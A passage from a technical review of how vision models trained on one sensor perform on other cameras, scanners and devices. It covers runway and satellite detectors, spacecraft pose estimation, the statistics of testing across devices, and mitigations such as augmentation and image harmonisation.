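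PhiSat-1 ran CloudScout in orbit, and Du and colleagues describe the mission as a successful demonstration. However, they report no accuracy on HyperScout-2 images, and a network can run reliably on a satellite while mislabelling images. Their survey also covers two other systems. For a satellite camera called D-Sense, Mateo-Garcia and colleagues trained a network on Sentinel-2 images and four images from the new camera. Four images can help to adjust a network, but they are too few to estimate its error rate. The team had also tried shifting one camera's brightness values to match the other's, but settled on retraining the network on the ground and sending up the new version. The other system, RaVAEn, runs on a satellite of the company D-Orbit and classifies clouds after learning from a few labelled examples.

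### Runway detectors trained without an aircraft

Aircraft developers can collect real images before they rely on a model, as Xwing did on its cargo flights, but they need an aircraft and dozens of landings. The public runway dataset LARD uses images from Google Earth Studio instead. Its training images show 32 runways at 16 airports. Its synthetic test images show 79 runways at 40 other airports, so they test whether a detector can find an unfamiliar runway.

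The 103 real frames are for a different test. They show 38 runways, five of which are also in the synthetic training set. If a detector finds one of those five in synthetic images but misses it in real footage, it can't be because the runway was unfamiliar.

The real frames are themselves proxy data, though. LARD's task assumes a nose-mounted camera, while most of the footage comes from cockpit cameras. The videos also lack a record of the lens and the aircraft's position, so Ducoffe and colleagues could give only the time left until landing as a rough substitute for distance. The frames can therefore be used to test whether a detector marks the runway correctly in the picture, but not whether software would calculate the right aircraft position from it.

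Ducoffe and colleagues published no detector scores, but in *YOLO-RWY*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2024) later trained a detector only on LARD's synthetic images. They measured its average precision, averaged over thresholds from 50% to 95% for how much a predicted box must overlap the true one. The detector scored 0.760 on the synthetic test images, 0.611 on ordinary real frames, and 0.413 on real frames with difficult conditions.

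The lowest score is partly due to the scenes, because LARD's synthetic images show only clear daylight. Even on ordinary frames, the loss of 0.149 reflects different airports, camera positions and hand-drawn labels as well as different cameras. Li and colleagues also raised the detector's score on all the real frames from 0.578 to 0.707 by doubling the width and height of its input from 640 to 1280 pixels, although it then processed 46 images per second instead of 154. A larger input may improve the synthetic score too, so the gap between the real and synthetic scores may not have narrowed. Still, a developer should try a larger input before spending months on a more realistic simulator.

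A test on proxy data can also fail to show which of two designs is better. Li and colleagues credit their design with an improvement of 0.8% on synthetic images and 18.7% on the difficult real frames. A team without real frames would have seen little reason to adopt it. Further training on real images raised the score on the difficult frames again, from 0.413 to 0.579.

Another way to prepare for an unknown camera is to train on several simulators. For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors with the same architecture and settings. Five used images from one generator each, five used all the generators but one, and one used all five. The detector trained on all five did best on average, and the one trained only on X-Plane did poorly on the other generators.

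The detectors trained on four generators are the most informative for someone waiting for a new camera, because the fifth generator stands in for the unknown source. They did almost as well as the detector trained on all five, even on the generator left out of their training. This is encouraging, but how hard the test is depends on which generator the team leaves out. ArcGIS and Bing Maps both lay flat satellite photographs over a model of the terrain, and detectors trained on one did reasonably well on the other. Leaving out Bing Maps while keeping ArcGIS is therefore an easy test. A harder test would leave out every generator that works in a similar way.

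Even perfect agreement among the five generators would not show that a detector works with a real camera, because the generators have too much in common. They all receive the same scenario file, which sets the image size and field of view. All the images show good weather. During quality control, the team removed images in which the runway markings were missing or badly degraded. That was sensible for a training set, but it makes the test easier than one that includes worn runways. None of the tests included the noise, glare or motion blur of a physical camera. A detector that is sensitive to one of these can score well on all five generators and still fail in flight.

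Bougacha and colleagues tested their detectors only on generated images. But they have published all eleven detectors, so another team could run them on LARD's real frames and see whether the all-source detector still performs best. With 103 frames, the test would probably reveal only large differences between the detectors.

### Approaching a satellite that nobody can photograph beforehand

To repair an old satellite or remove it from orbit, a spacecraft has to fly close to it. The satellite may have no working radio and no markers on its surface, so the spacecraft has to work out the satellite's position and orientation using its own sensors. A single camera is attractive because it is light and uses little power. But a neural network needs thousands of close-up pictures of the satellite, and nobody can take any in space before the mission.

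In *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision*, Park and D'Amico (2024) describe a strategy they have developed over several papers. They train a network on computer-generated images, test it on laboratory photographs of a model of the target, connect it to navigation software, and finally let it learn from images taken during the approach.

Their example is Tango, a satellite from the earlier PRISMA mission. The dataset has about 60,000 synthetic images of it. The network locates known points on the satellite's surface, such as corners, and standard geometry then gives the position and orientation. During training, the team distorts the images heavily, for example by repainting them in random artistic styles, so that the network relies on the satellite's shape more than its texture.

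For the laboratory images, robots position a camera and a model of Tango in a dark room. Large light boxes imitate the soft light that the Earth reflects (6,740 images), and a lamp imitates direct sunlight (2,791 images). The facility's calibration supplies the true position and orientation for each image. In the earlier paper, *Online Supervised Training of Spaceborne Vision during Proximity Operations*, Park and D'Amico (2023) also tested four networks on 25 labelled images from the PRISMA flight itself. The table gives the average orientation error in degrees over five training runs.

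| Network | Synthetic | Laboratory, light boxes | Laboratory, lamp | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPNv2, small, batch normalisation | 0.71 | 6.33 | 10.58 | 7.63 |
| SPNv2, small, group normalisation | 0.73 | 5.28 | 9.13 | 2.92 |
| SPNv2, large | 0.56 | 4.09 | 5.59 | 5.29 |
| ViTPose | 1.01 | 8.00 | 16.89 | 13.11 |

The synthetic test verifies that the network can do the task and that the geometry and labels are correct. It predicted flight performance very poorly, because the errors in flight were 4 to 13 times as large. The laboratory tests were much better predictors. For three of the four networks, the flight error lay between the errors under the two kinds of laboratory lighting. ViTPose had the worst result in every column.

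The laboratory images were less reliable for choosing the best network. Park and D'Amico write that the large version of SPNv2 performs best on all types of image, but in their table the small version with group normalisation has a lower error on flight images, 2.92 degrees against 5.29 for the large version. (The two small versions differ in how they rescale signals between layers.) There were only 25 flight images, so this reversal could be due to chance. A mission team would have had no flight images, so it would reasonably have picked the large version.

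Laboratory photographs include sensor noise and lens imperfections that a renderer may leave out. But they verify the operational camera only if the team takes them with that camera or an identical unit. Park and D'Amico also point out that the inexpensive model of Tango has different materials and surfaces from the real satellite. Wear on the camera and its target in space is also hard to model. A laboratory could photograph weathered samples of the same materials, but it would still have to guess their condition after years in orbit.

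Laboratory images also lose some of their value as a test when developers use them to improve the network. The winners of a 2021 competition with this dataset trained on the laboratory images without their labels, so their scores don't measure accuracy on a camera absent from the training data. Park and D'Amico trained their next network, SPNv3, on synthetic images alone, and report that a mid-size version would have won the category for light-box images. But they also used scores on the laboratory images to compare many designs, so those images partly served as a validation set. A new set of photographs, preferably from another camera, would give a fairer estimate of the chosen design's accuracy.

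The final stage takes place in space, where nobody can label the images by hand, so navigation software generates the labels. It combines the network's measurements with the laws of orbital motion and rotation to track the target over time, and it rejects points that don't fit. If the network misplaces several points in one image, the software can still estimate their correct positions from the preceding motion. These estimates become the labels for further training. To limit computation and vary the views more, the spacecraft trains the network on only one image in ten and adjusts the weights once each time.

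Park and D'Amico tested this procedure on two simulated approaches, each lasting two orbits and consisting of 2,371 laboratory photographs. In the first, the spacecraft kept a constant distance while the target turned about one axis. In the second, it moved closer along a spiral while the target turned about two axes, which gave the camera more varied views. They stopped the initial training early to imitate weaker networks. Online training reduced the navigation errors in both approaches if the network had completed more than about 8 of the planned 30 rounds of initial training. In the first approach, a network with 10 rounds reached the same orientation error that a fully trained one had on synthetic images.

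Park and D'Amico's later paper describes this as fully closing the gap in orientation. The result comes from laboratory images, though, and the distance estimate did not improve as much. When the target stayed at about the same distance, the images contained little information about that distance, and a substantial error along the camera's line of sight remained after two orbits. The software creates the training labels from its own estimates, so the labels can contain such errors too. Park and D'Amico leave the long-term effect to future work.

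In flight, the ground team would also have no true position to compare with. They could check whether the outputs of the network and the navigation software match, but each depends on the other, so both could be wrong even when they match. A second kind of sensor, such as a lidar, could check the distance independently, but it would add weight and use more power.

The retrained network also differs from the one the team tested on the ground. In the laboratory, Park and D'Amico checked whether learning from one approach made the network worse on the full set of light-box images. Its errors stayed about the same after the first approach, and its orientation error fell after the second, which had more varied views.

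## What does a test on one sensor leave unverified?

Suppose the operational camera has arrived and a model correctly classifies 95% of 10,000 new images from it. If the images are independent and cover the ODD, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy on that camera is about ±0.4 percentage points. But every image came from the same device, so the test has a sample size of one for estimating accuracy on other devices.

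### One device gives no measure of the spread

Write the model's true accuracy on device $j$ as $\mu + b_j$. Here $\mu$ is the average accuracy over all the devices of interest, and $b_j$ is how far device $j$ lies above or below that average. The deviations $b_j$ have variance $\tau^2$. A test with $n$ images on device 1 also has a random sampling error $e$ with variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is $0.95 \times 0.05$ in this example. If the developer uses the test score to predict the accuracy on device 2, the error of the prediction is

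$$(\mu+b_1+e)-(\mu+b_2)=b_1-b_2+e, \qquad \text{with variance } 2\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The between-device variance counts twice because both the tested device and the new one deviate from the average. More images reduce only $\sigma^2/n$.

If accuracy varies between devices with a standard deviation of 3 points, $2\tau^2$ is 18 squared points. With 10,000 test images from one device, $\sigma^2/n$ is about 0.05, so the 95% interval for a new device is $\pm 1.96\sqrt{18.05}$, or about ±8.3 points. The interval would be ±8.5 points with 500 images and still ±8.3 with a million. For estimating the average $\mu$, 10,000 images from one device give about as much precision as 53 images from 53 different devices.

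The developer also cannot learn from this test that the standard deviation is 3 points, because estimating a variance takes at least two devices and this test has only one. The table shows how the interval for another device depends on the number of devices tested, assuming a standard deviation of 3 points throughout and plenty of images from each device.

| Devices tested | Interval if the standard deviation is already known | Interval if it has to be estimated from these devices |
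|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.3 points | None |
| 2 | ±7.2 | ±47 |
| 5 | ±6.4 | ±9.1 |
| 10 | ±6.2 | ±7.1 |
| 30 | ±6.0 | ±6.2 |

Testing on two devices can expose a gross failure but is almost useless for estimating $\tau$, the spread in performance between devices. Borrowing a value of $\tau$ from another project is also risky, because the effect of changing devices can differ greatly between systems. The scores of Skrede and colleagues' tumour-outlining network had a standard deviation of less than one point across five slide scanners, while the wrong-referral rate of De Fauw and colleagues' eye system rose from 5.5% to 46.6% on a second scanner type.

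Medical statisticians do the same calculation for hospitals. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will die in hospital. Over 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, its average AUROC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The groups differed in patients and treatment as well as equipment, so the spread doesn't isolate the effect of sensors. It does show that a good result at one site would have revealed little about how well the model would perform at another. According to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, most studies of AI for breast screening evaluate one algorithm at one site, on one device from one manufacturer.

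For a single-source model, the interval of ±8.3 points is probably too optimistic. The formula treats the tested device as a random draw, but the developer trained the model on data from that same device, which tends to raise the model's score on it. When it does, accuracy on other devices will be lower on average, as well as uncertain. Testing on a device left out of training avoids this bias.

The calculation also assumes that device effects follow a bell curve. That can't be exactly right near the top of the scale, where 95 plus 8.3 exceeds the maximum of 100, and it may be badly wrong at the bottom. De Fauw and colleagues' system lost 41 points of accuracy, nearly ten times the standard deviation of about 4.2 points that the formula gives for the difference between two devices. Sensors may fall into groups, with small differences within each group and large ones between groups, as with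 the Hologic, Siemens and GE mammography machines.

Adding devices to the test set helps only if the developer checks the score for each device. Van Calster and colleagues cite a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays from several sites. Its AUROC was 0.78 on a random test split. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when the researchers compared only patients who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52, close to guessing, when they also matched the scanner and details of hospital procedure, such as the urgency of the order. The network's score on the random split therefore depended largely on differences in patients, scanners and hospital procedure.

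### How many devices would have to pass?

Often the developer only needs to know whether the model meets its requirement on each device. This version of the problem needs no bell curve. If a share $q$ of all devices would fail, the probability that $k$ randomly chosen devices all pass is $(1-q)^k$. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for $q$ gives the 95% upper bound on the failing share:

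$$q \le 1-0.05^{1/k}$$

After one device passes, the upper bound on the share of devices that would fail is 95%, at 95% confidence. If 95% of devices would fail, there would still be a one in twenty chance of picking one that passes. Five passes lower the bound to 45%, ten to 26% and 59 to 5%. To get below 1%, a developer would need to test 299 devices without a failure.

These figures depend above all on the developer choosing devices at random from the population on which the model will run, with every device equally likely to be picked. Companies rarely do this. They test cameras they own or borrow from a supplier, who has little reason to lend a bad unit. Five units from one production batch may share a defect, in which case testing all five reveals little more than testing one. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* argues that, for patients too, reasoning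 from a larger population has a firm theoretical basis but depends on how the data relate to that population.

The bound also assumes that each device's test result is correct, which requires enough images per device, and that the model doesn't change between tests. If the developer retrains the model after a failure, even on the same data, the count starts again, because the same training data can produce models that behave differently on new devices (underspecification).

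Small populations are easier to check. Suppose an operator has ten aircraft, picks five at random and finds that the model passes on all of them. If four of the ten would fail, the chance of this result would be only 2.4%, so the operator can be 95% confident that at most three would fail. The operator could also test the other five and would then need no statistics. Similarly, a market with six scanner models is too small for a sample of 59, but it may be possible to test all six.

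It is also sensible to choose the test camera deliberately rather than at random. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, argue that developers should look for test data likely to reveal defects, because nobody can cover every situation a system may meet. When they extended the test sets of a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track detector in this way, the measured performance fell. For cameras, this approach means testing on the one whose images look least like the training images. A failure on that camera shows where the model needs work. A pass doesn't give a percentage like the ones above, since the choice was deliberate, but it can be more reassuring than a pass on a random camera that happens to resemble the old one.

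### What theory offers without a test on the new sensor

If no device of the new type is available, a developer might hope to calculate a limit on the error instead. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove one for classifiers that give yes-or-no answers. Let $h$ be the trained classifier, chosen from a set of possible classifiers $\mathcal H$, and let $\varepsilon_A(h)$ and $\varepsilon_B(h)$ be its error rates on images from sensors A and B. Then

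$$\varepsilon_B(h)\le \varepsilon_A(h)+\tfrac12 d(A,B)+\lambda.$$

The divergence $d(A,B)$ measures how different the two sensors' images are for classifiers in $\mathcal H$. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of the images from A and some fraction of the images from B. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of classifiers. The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of error rates on A and B that a single classifier in $\mathcal H$ can achieve, and $h^*$ is the classifier that achieves it.

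The proof starts from the fact that when $h$ is wrong about an image from B, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two classifiers disagree. The error of $h$ on B is therefore at most the error of $h^*$ on B plus their rate of disagreement on B. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on A by at most half the divergence. On A, they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $\varepsilon_A(h)+\varepsilon_A(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

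| Term | What the developer needs to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Error on the old sensor, $\varepsilon_A(h)$ | Labelled images from A |
| Half the divergence, $\tfrac12 d(A,B)$ | Unlabelled images from A and B |
| Joint error, $\lambda$ | Labelled images from A and B |

A test on sensor A gives only $\varepsilon_A(h)$. The developer can estimate the divergence using unlabelled images from the new camera, B. But $\lambda$ includes an error rate on B, so without labels from B the developer has to assume a value for $\lambda$. A small $\lambda$ is often plausible when only the camera changes, because the correct label for a scene stays the same and both cameras may capture enough detail to determine it. It is less plausible if B's resolution is too low to show a distant pedestrian.

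The bound is rarely useful as a number. To estimate the divergence, engineers can train a classifier to tell images from A and B apart. If even the best classifier mislabels 45% of the images from each sensor, close to the 50% expected from guessing, half the divergence is still 0.1, which adds 10 percentage points to the bound. Bender and colleagues' network could identify photoacoustic devices almost perfectly. When sensors are that easy to tell apart, half the divergence is near 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. The model may still work on the new sensor, since the images may differ in ways that don't affect its answers.

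A further term accounts for the limited number of unlabelled images and grows with the flexibility of the classifiers. Flexibility here means the VC dimension, roughly the largest number of examples the classifiers could label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 1,000, which is small for a modern network, and 10,000 images from each sensor, the term is about 5.6, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues' result is therefore more useful for identifying the missing evidence than for certifying a particular network.

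A more practical method is to forecast performance from the conditions in which the system will operate. In *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021) tested a pedestrian detector on 10,000 images from the BDD street collection and recorded how often it missed people in different conditions, such as brightness and the number of pedestrians in view. To forecast performance in a new domain, they weighted these miss rates by how common each condition is there. The forecasts were within 5% of the measured performance on other BDD images and had a bias of 10% or less on two other street collections.

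For example, if a detector misses 10% of pedestrians by day and 30% at night, and half of the pedestrians in a new area appear at night, the forecast miss rate there is 20%. This works only if the miss rate in each condition stays the same, as O'Brien and colleagues state. If a new camera's smaller pixels raise the night-time miss rate to 50%, the true overall rate is 30%, but the forecast is still 20%. The good results on other collections are also weak evidence for single-source testing, because BDD contains images from many cameras.

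### The same camera model, in another unit or a later year

Two cameras of the same model may not produce the same images, because individual units differ from the start and each one changes in service.

**Manufacturing differences.** Lens makers can't place every surface exactly where the design puts it. *Task-Driven Lens Design* (2023) simulated three imperfect copies of each of several lenses and tested them with a network trained on images from the perfect design. The errors lowered the network's accuracy, though less for lenses designed for classification than for lenses designed to give a sharp image. *Computational Optics for Mobile Terminals in Mass Production* (2023) tested networks that sharpen phone pictures. A network with fixed weights could not correct the different blur of every unit, and the results varied most towards the edges of the picture, where a car's camera tends to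 show people at the roadside.

In another simulation, *The Differentiable Lens* (2022) calculated how random production errors in 10,000 simulated builds would affect object detection on BDD images. Average precision was between 25 and 34 points for the perfect lenses, and the errors changed it by at most 0.2 points on average across builds. This suggests that such differences hardly matter on average, but individual units could still be much worse. The mean would also drop by 0.2 points if 99 units in 100 were perfect and the hundredth lost 20 points, so a manufacturer that sells all hundred needs the result for the worst unit.

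Many car cameras look through the windscreen, so it is part of the acquisition chain. *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (2023) explains that manufacturers have for decades accepted a windscreen if it hardly disturbed a human driver's view. One of the usual measures, refractive power, can't capture some distortions that affect AI models. *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023) reports that windscreen distortions can significantly reduce a model's performance, and that cameras with long lenses and fine resolution are more sensitive to them. Replacing a cracked windscreen could therefore change the model's accuracy, even if the new one meets every existing requirement.

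Dirt can have a much larger effect. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) trained a network on clean street images to assign each pixel to a class such as road or car. The network was scored by mean intersection over union, which measures how closely the predicted area for each class matches the correct one and averages the result over the classes. It scored 56.6% on clean images and 34.8% on images from a soiled lens. Part of this drop is unavoidable because mud hides some of the scene. A test that uses only clean images from the operational camera would miss the entire drop.

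**Recalibration.** Technicians measure a camera's lens distortion and alignment from time to time, and software uses the values to correct the image. *Learning Camera Miscalibration Detection* (2020) compares calibrations from different days for each of two cameras used in the KITTI recordings. Relative to a reference day, pixels moved by an average of 0.12 to 0.93 pixels for one camera and 0.78 to 2.37 pixels for the other, possibly because of poor calibration of the second camera on one or more of the days.

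A shift of a couple of pixels can matter at long range. For the level camera in the earlier example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a height of 1.5 m, the road 100 m ahead appears 15 rows below the image centre. If recalibration moved that part of the image up by 2.37 rows, a model that used the old relation between row and distance would estimate the distance as about 119 m. At 30 m, the same shift would add only about 1.5 m to the estimate.

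**Ageing, firmware and remounting.** There is less published evidence on these changes, and much of it comes from simulation. *KS(conf)* (2018), a paper on detecting when a network operates outside its specification, lists incorrect installation, wrong exposure and broken pixels as possible causes. Its experiments imitated such changes by blurring ordinary photographs, adding noise and turning some pixels black or white. Data from real cameras followed for years would be better evidence. On software, de Vries found that recall rates in breast screening changed with the software version of one mammography machine. On remounting, CamShift shows how much a different camera position can reduce performance, but its two sets of cameras were further apart than two careful installations of the same camera on the same type of vehicle would be.

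A model's average accuracy can stay the same across devices even when it gets different cases wrong on each one, as with the slide scanners. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) therefore proposes measuring *instability*, the percentage of nearly identical inputs that produce different outputs on different devices.

### Does a system for one site need to work elsewhere?

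Some researchers think it is a mistake to demand that a model do well at other sites or on other equipment. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, imagine a model that predicts which patients at hospital A will catch a contagious infection. It helps hospital A prevent outbreaks but does badly at hospital B, because A has a policy to control antibiotic use and B doesn't. The researchers see no reason for A to stop using it. In their view, developers who insist on a universal model often get one that is mediocre everywhere, because it can't use local regularities that predict the outcome well.

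Some evidence supports this view. In the intensive-care study *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, simple models trained only on a hospital's own data often did better than complex models trained elsewhere. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, calls the demand for models that work at every hospital "a bit misplaced", but he says models based on biology alone should work for everyone.

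O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, have the opposite worry, that developers present models as general when they aren't. Their clearest example is a network that identifies animals in photos from automatic wildlife cameras. Its developers trained it on more than 3 million images from 18 American studies. It was about 97% accurate on images from those studies, but only about 36% accurate on the worst of the other collections from the same region. Such collections can differ in backgrounds and animals as well as cameras, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of sensor shift, but it shows that even a large collection from many sites may leave out conditions that matter.

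The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. O’Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that the only true evaluation for a particular use is a test on data from that use, which is also what hospital A needs. Futoma and colleagues list CT scanners among the threats to a model's performance, and accept that only data from several centres can show whether it works at a new one. They differ mainly about the goal. O’Shea-Wheller and Murray still hope for general models and better ways to test them, while Futoma and colleagues think a universal model is effectively impossible in much of medicine. Neither article gives a developer grounds to claim that a model tested on one sensor will work on another.

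The case for local models is also weaker for sensors than for medical practice. An antibiotic policy affects who becomes ill, so a model that uses it predicts better. A camera's noise pattern has no effect on whether a pedestrian is in the road, so a model that ignores it should lose little accuracy. Camera geometry is an exception, because the relation between image row and distance is useful as long as the camera isn't moved.

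A local result holds only while local conditions stay the same. A hospital is more likely to know that it has changed its antibiotic policy than that a supplier has changed how a scanner sharpens its images. Futoma and colleagues therefore require, as a minimum, that a model keeps working on new patients at its own site. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, go further and want every site to test a model before using it and regularly afterwards. (Shah is one of them, so this is not independent support.) A site can begin by running the model in the background, where staff do not act on its outputs but compare them with the true diagnoses.

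A trial of Google's breast-screening system shows why testing before use matters. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the system found more cancers than the first human reader (sensitivity 0.541 against 0.437) on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The system then ran at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without influencing care. The data had shifted enough at those sites that the team had to reset the system's decision threshold. Different machines, new software, different patients and other changes can cause such a shift, and it occurred here despite the size of the earlier test.

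Without repeated tests, a site may not discover a problem until it has caused harm. In the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, O’Shea-Wheller warns that people often fail to notice a model's errors until the model has done extensive damage.

Local testing suits a hospital with three scanners much better than a carmaker with a million cars. Each car has its own camera unit, windscreen and mounting, so each is in effect a separate site, and nobody can label test images from all of them. The manufacturer has to test a random sample of cars and accept some uncertainty about the rest. If all 59 cars in a sample pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of cars that would fail is about 5%, or 50,000 cars. To lower that bound to 1,000 cars, about 3,000 sampled cars would all have to pass.

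## How can dependence on one sensor be reduced?

There are several ways to make a model less dependent on its training sensor so that it passes tests on more devices. Some only change the training data. Others need images from a new sensor, and one changes the model while it is in use.

### Training on several sensors

A model trained on one camera can treat that camera's height and focal length as constants. If the training images come from many cameras, this assumption causes errors, so training favours features that work for all the cameras. The developer needs labelled images from several sensors, but none from the sensor the model will eventually use.

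Koledić and colleagues measured the benefit in the CARLA simulator. They varied each camera's tilt, height, vertical focal length, image height and optical centre, and trained networks to estimate distances from single images. The test images came from cameras with random values of all five properties. Each figure is the average error as a share of the true distance.

| Cameras in the training data | Network receives only the image | Network also receives the camera's parameters |
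|---|---|---|
| One fixed camera | 30.1% | Not tested |
| Three values of each property | 14.3% | 7.8% |
| Random values across the whole range | 7.1% | 3.6% |

Random cameras cut the error by three quarters even when the network received no information about them. It could apparently infer the camera from cues in the image, such as the height of the horizon. (The networks in the last column also have extra layers, but with random cameras these layers alone reduced the error only from 7.1% to 6.6%.)

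A real project may have three or four cameras, so its result would probably be closer to the middle row. The test cameras were also within the range that the random training cameras covered, so the experiment doesn't show what happens outside that range.

### Why environment and camera must not vary together

The easiest way to get images from several cameras is to combine existing collections. But each collection usually comes from one vehicle in one region, so a network can identify the camera from the region. Koledić and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which only one collection contains snow. The network could learn to recognise snow and apply the geometry of that collection's camera.

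Suppose a van with its camera 1.6 m above the road recorded all the snow images in a dataset, and a car with its camera at 1.2 m recorded everything else. If the car later drives in snow, the network may assume the van's camera height and estimate that a point on the road 30 m away is 40 m away. The training data included both snow and the car's camera, but no images of snow from that camera. A random test split would not reveal the error because it would lack those images too.

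The ideal dataset would include every camera in every environment, which means 60 combinations for six cameras and ten environments. Koledić and colleagues consider collecting such a dataset at full scale practically impossible. Mounting all six cameras on one vehicle is easier and covers the 60 combinations in ten drives, but the cameras' height and position vary much less. A team can also leave one combination out of training, such as the car's camera in snow, and use it as a test.

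### Simulating other sensors

Developers can also imitate other sensors by altering the training images at random, which is called *augmentation*. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as removing features. Randomly changing the colours of the training images, for example, makes colour a less reliable clue, so the model depends on it less. This helps if the new camera records colours differently, but it can make the model worse at reading traffic lights.

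Augmentation needs no images from the new sensor, but the developer has to guess how that sensor will differ. Altering a flat image also cannot imitate some differences. Cropping and enlarging an image imitates a longer lens, but no alteration can show what was outside the frame or what a higher camera would see over a parked car.

Koledić and colleagues tested two depth networks, EPCDepth and PlaneDepth, that use augmentation meant to help with such changes. After training on the KITTI street images, which come from one camera setup, the networks had errors of 30.1% and 32.7% on another street collection, DDAD. Monodepth2, an older network without this augmentation, had an error of 37.8%. But MonoViT, which also lacks the augmentation and has a different architecture, had the lowest error, 21.8%.

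A more elaborate approach is to learn which alterations to make. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception*, did this for detectors that combine a camera with radar. An image can be split into waves of different widths. The strength of each wave affects contrast, texture and sharpness, while its position determines where edges appear. The method changes only the strengths, so objects stay in place and their labels remain correct. It learns eight typical patterns of change from the training images. During training, it also measures how each altered image changes the detector's internal map of its surroundings, and adds similar changes to that map so the detector learns to cope with them. The method adds no steps to the detector after training.

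The team used two public collections, View-of-Delft (VoD) and TJ4DRadSet (TJ). They trained three detectors on each collection and tested them on the other. The scores are mAP in percent.

| Detector and direction | Ordinary training | Best of four general methods | Learned alterations | Ordinary training plus 20% of the new labelled data | Trained on the new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
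| BEVFusion, VoD to TJ | 22.0 | 22.8 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 35.5 |
| RaCFormer, VoD to TJ | 25.1 | 25.3 | 29.7 | 30.4 | 40.3 |
| RCBEVDet, VoD to TJ | 22.7 | 23.6 | 27.1 | 27.7 | 37.4 |
| BEVFusion, TJ to VoD | 32.1 | 33.4 | 37.7 | 37.6 | 49.3 |
| RaCFormer, TJ to VoD | 32.7 | 32.8 | 38.2 | 38.0 | 54.4 |
| RCBEVDet, TJ to VoD | 31.6 | 33.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 50.0 |

The learned alterations closed 25% to 40% of the gap to a detector trained on the new collection. They helped about as much as labelling a fifth of the new training data would have. Random changes to the wave strengths raised RaCFormer's score by only about 1 point in each direction.

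These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Qiu and colleagues say their method needs no data from the new collection, but they chose its settings, such as the number of patterns, by comparing scores on the new collections, which a developer waiting for a new sensor couldn't do. The tables also don't show how much scores vary between repeated training runs. Despite the paper's title, the two collections differ in roads and traffic as well as sensors, so the gains may have little to do with the sensors. The method also never alters the radar data.

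### Converting every image to a standard form

Software can convert each image to match the training images, so that the model does not have to be prepared for different ones. Part of this conversion is simple if the camera's focal length is known. If the training camera had a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the new one has 1,500, shrinking the new image to two thirds of its width and height makes the focal lengths equal. Images from a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels would have to be enlarged, which adds no detail.

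Software can also correct lens distortion and a small tilt, because these change only where each ray of light lands in the image. A change in camera height is much harder to correct because the new camera sees different surfaces. CamShift needed a three-dimensional model of every scene to convert an SUV's view to a subcompact's.

This kind of conversion needs an accurate calibration of the new camera but no labels. It doesn't work for differences that geometry can't describe, such as the way an X-ray machine processes brightness. The simplest correction for those is a linear adjustment of overall brightness and contrast, but *Learning to Harmonize Cross-Vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* finds that linear corrections can't remove the differences between manufacturers. Suppose one machine records three tissues as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and another records their squares,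 0.06, 0.25 and 1. A linear correction that restores the lowest and highest values turns the middle one into 0.4 instead of 0.5. The paper therefore fits a curve to the brightness values. The same curve applies to the whole image, so an engineer can inspect the curve.

Neural networks can make more complicated corrections. *AI normalization tool restores cross-scanner X-ray accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Scientific Reports* paper on one such network, HINT-Net. A single network converts images between several types of scanner and can correct different parts of an image differently. On two public collections of chest X-rays, Shenzhen and Montgomery, the conversion raised the AUROC of one tuberculosis classifier from 0.64 to 0.91 and that of another from 0.78 to 0.97.

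Yesil concludes that correcting the images works better than retraining the classifier for every clinic. The summary includes no result for a retrained classifier, so it doesn't support that conclusion. The two collections may also differ in ways other than their scanners.

A network that redraws medical images could also remove a sign of disease, and Yesil warns that HINT-Net might smooth out subtle lesions. HINT-Net scored above 0.98 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, on X-rays with artificially altered brightness, but only 0.78 on the two real collections. A small lesion covers so few pixels that losing it would barely affect this score.

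A converter usually needs sample images from the new machine. Zarei, Abadi and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Imaging-Guided Harmonization of Chest X-rays Using a Generative Adversarial Neural Network*, avoided this by training only on simulated X-rays, for which the noise-free original is known. They tested the converter on simulated images, physical models of the body and patients' X-rays. For CT scans, *Harmonizing the National Lung Screening Trial* describes software that standardises resolution and sharpness and extends the field of view. The extension can make body measurements comparable between scans, but doctors should not look for tumours in the added area, because the scanner never recorded it.

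### Features that do not reveal the device

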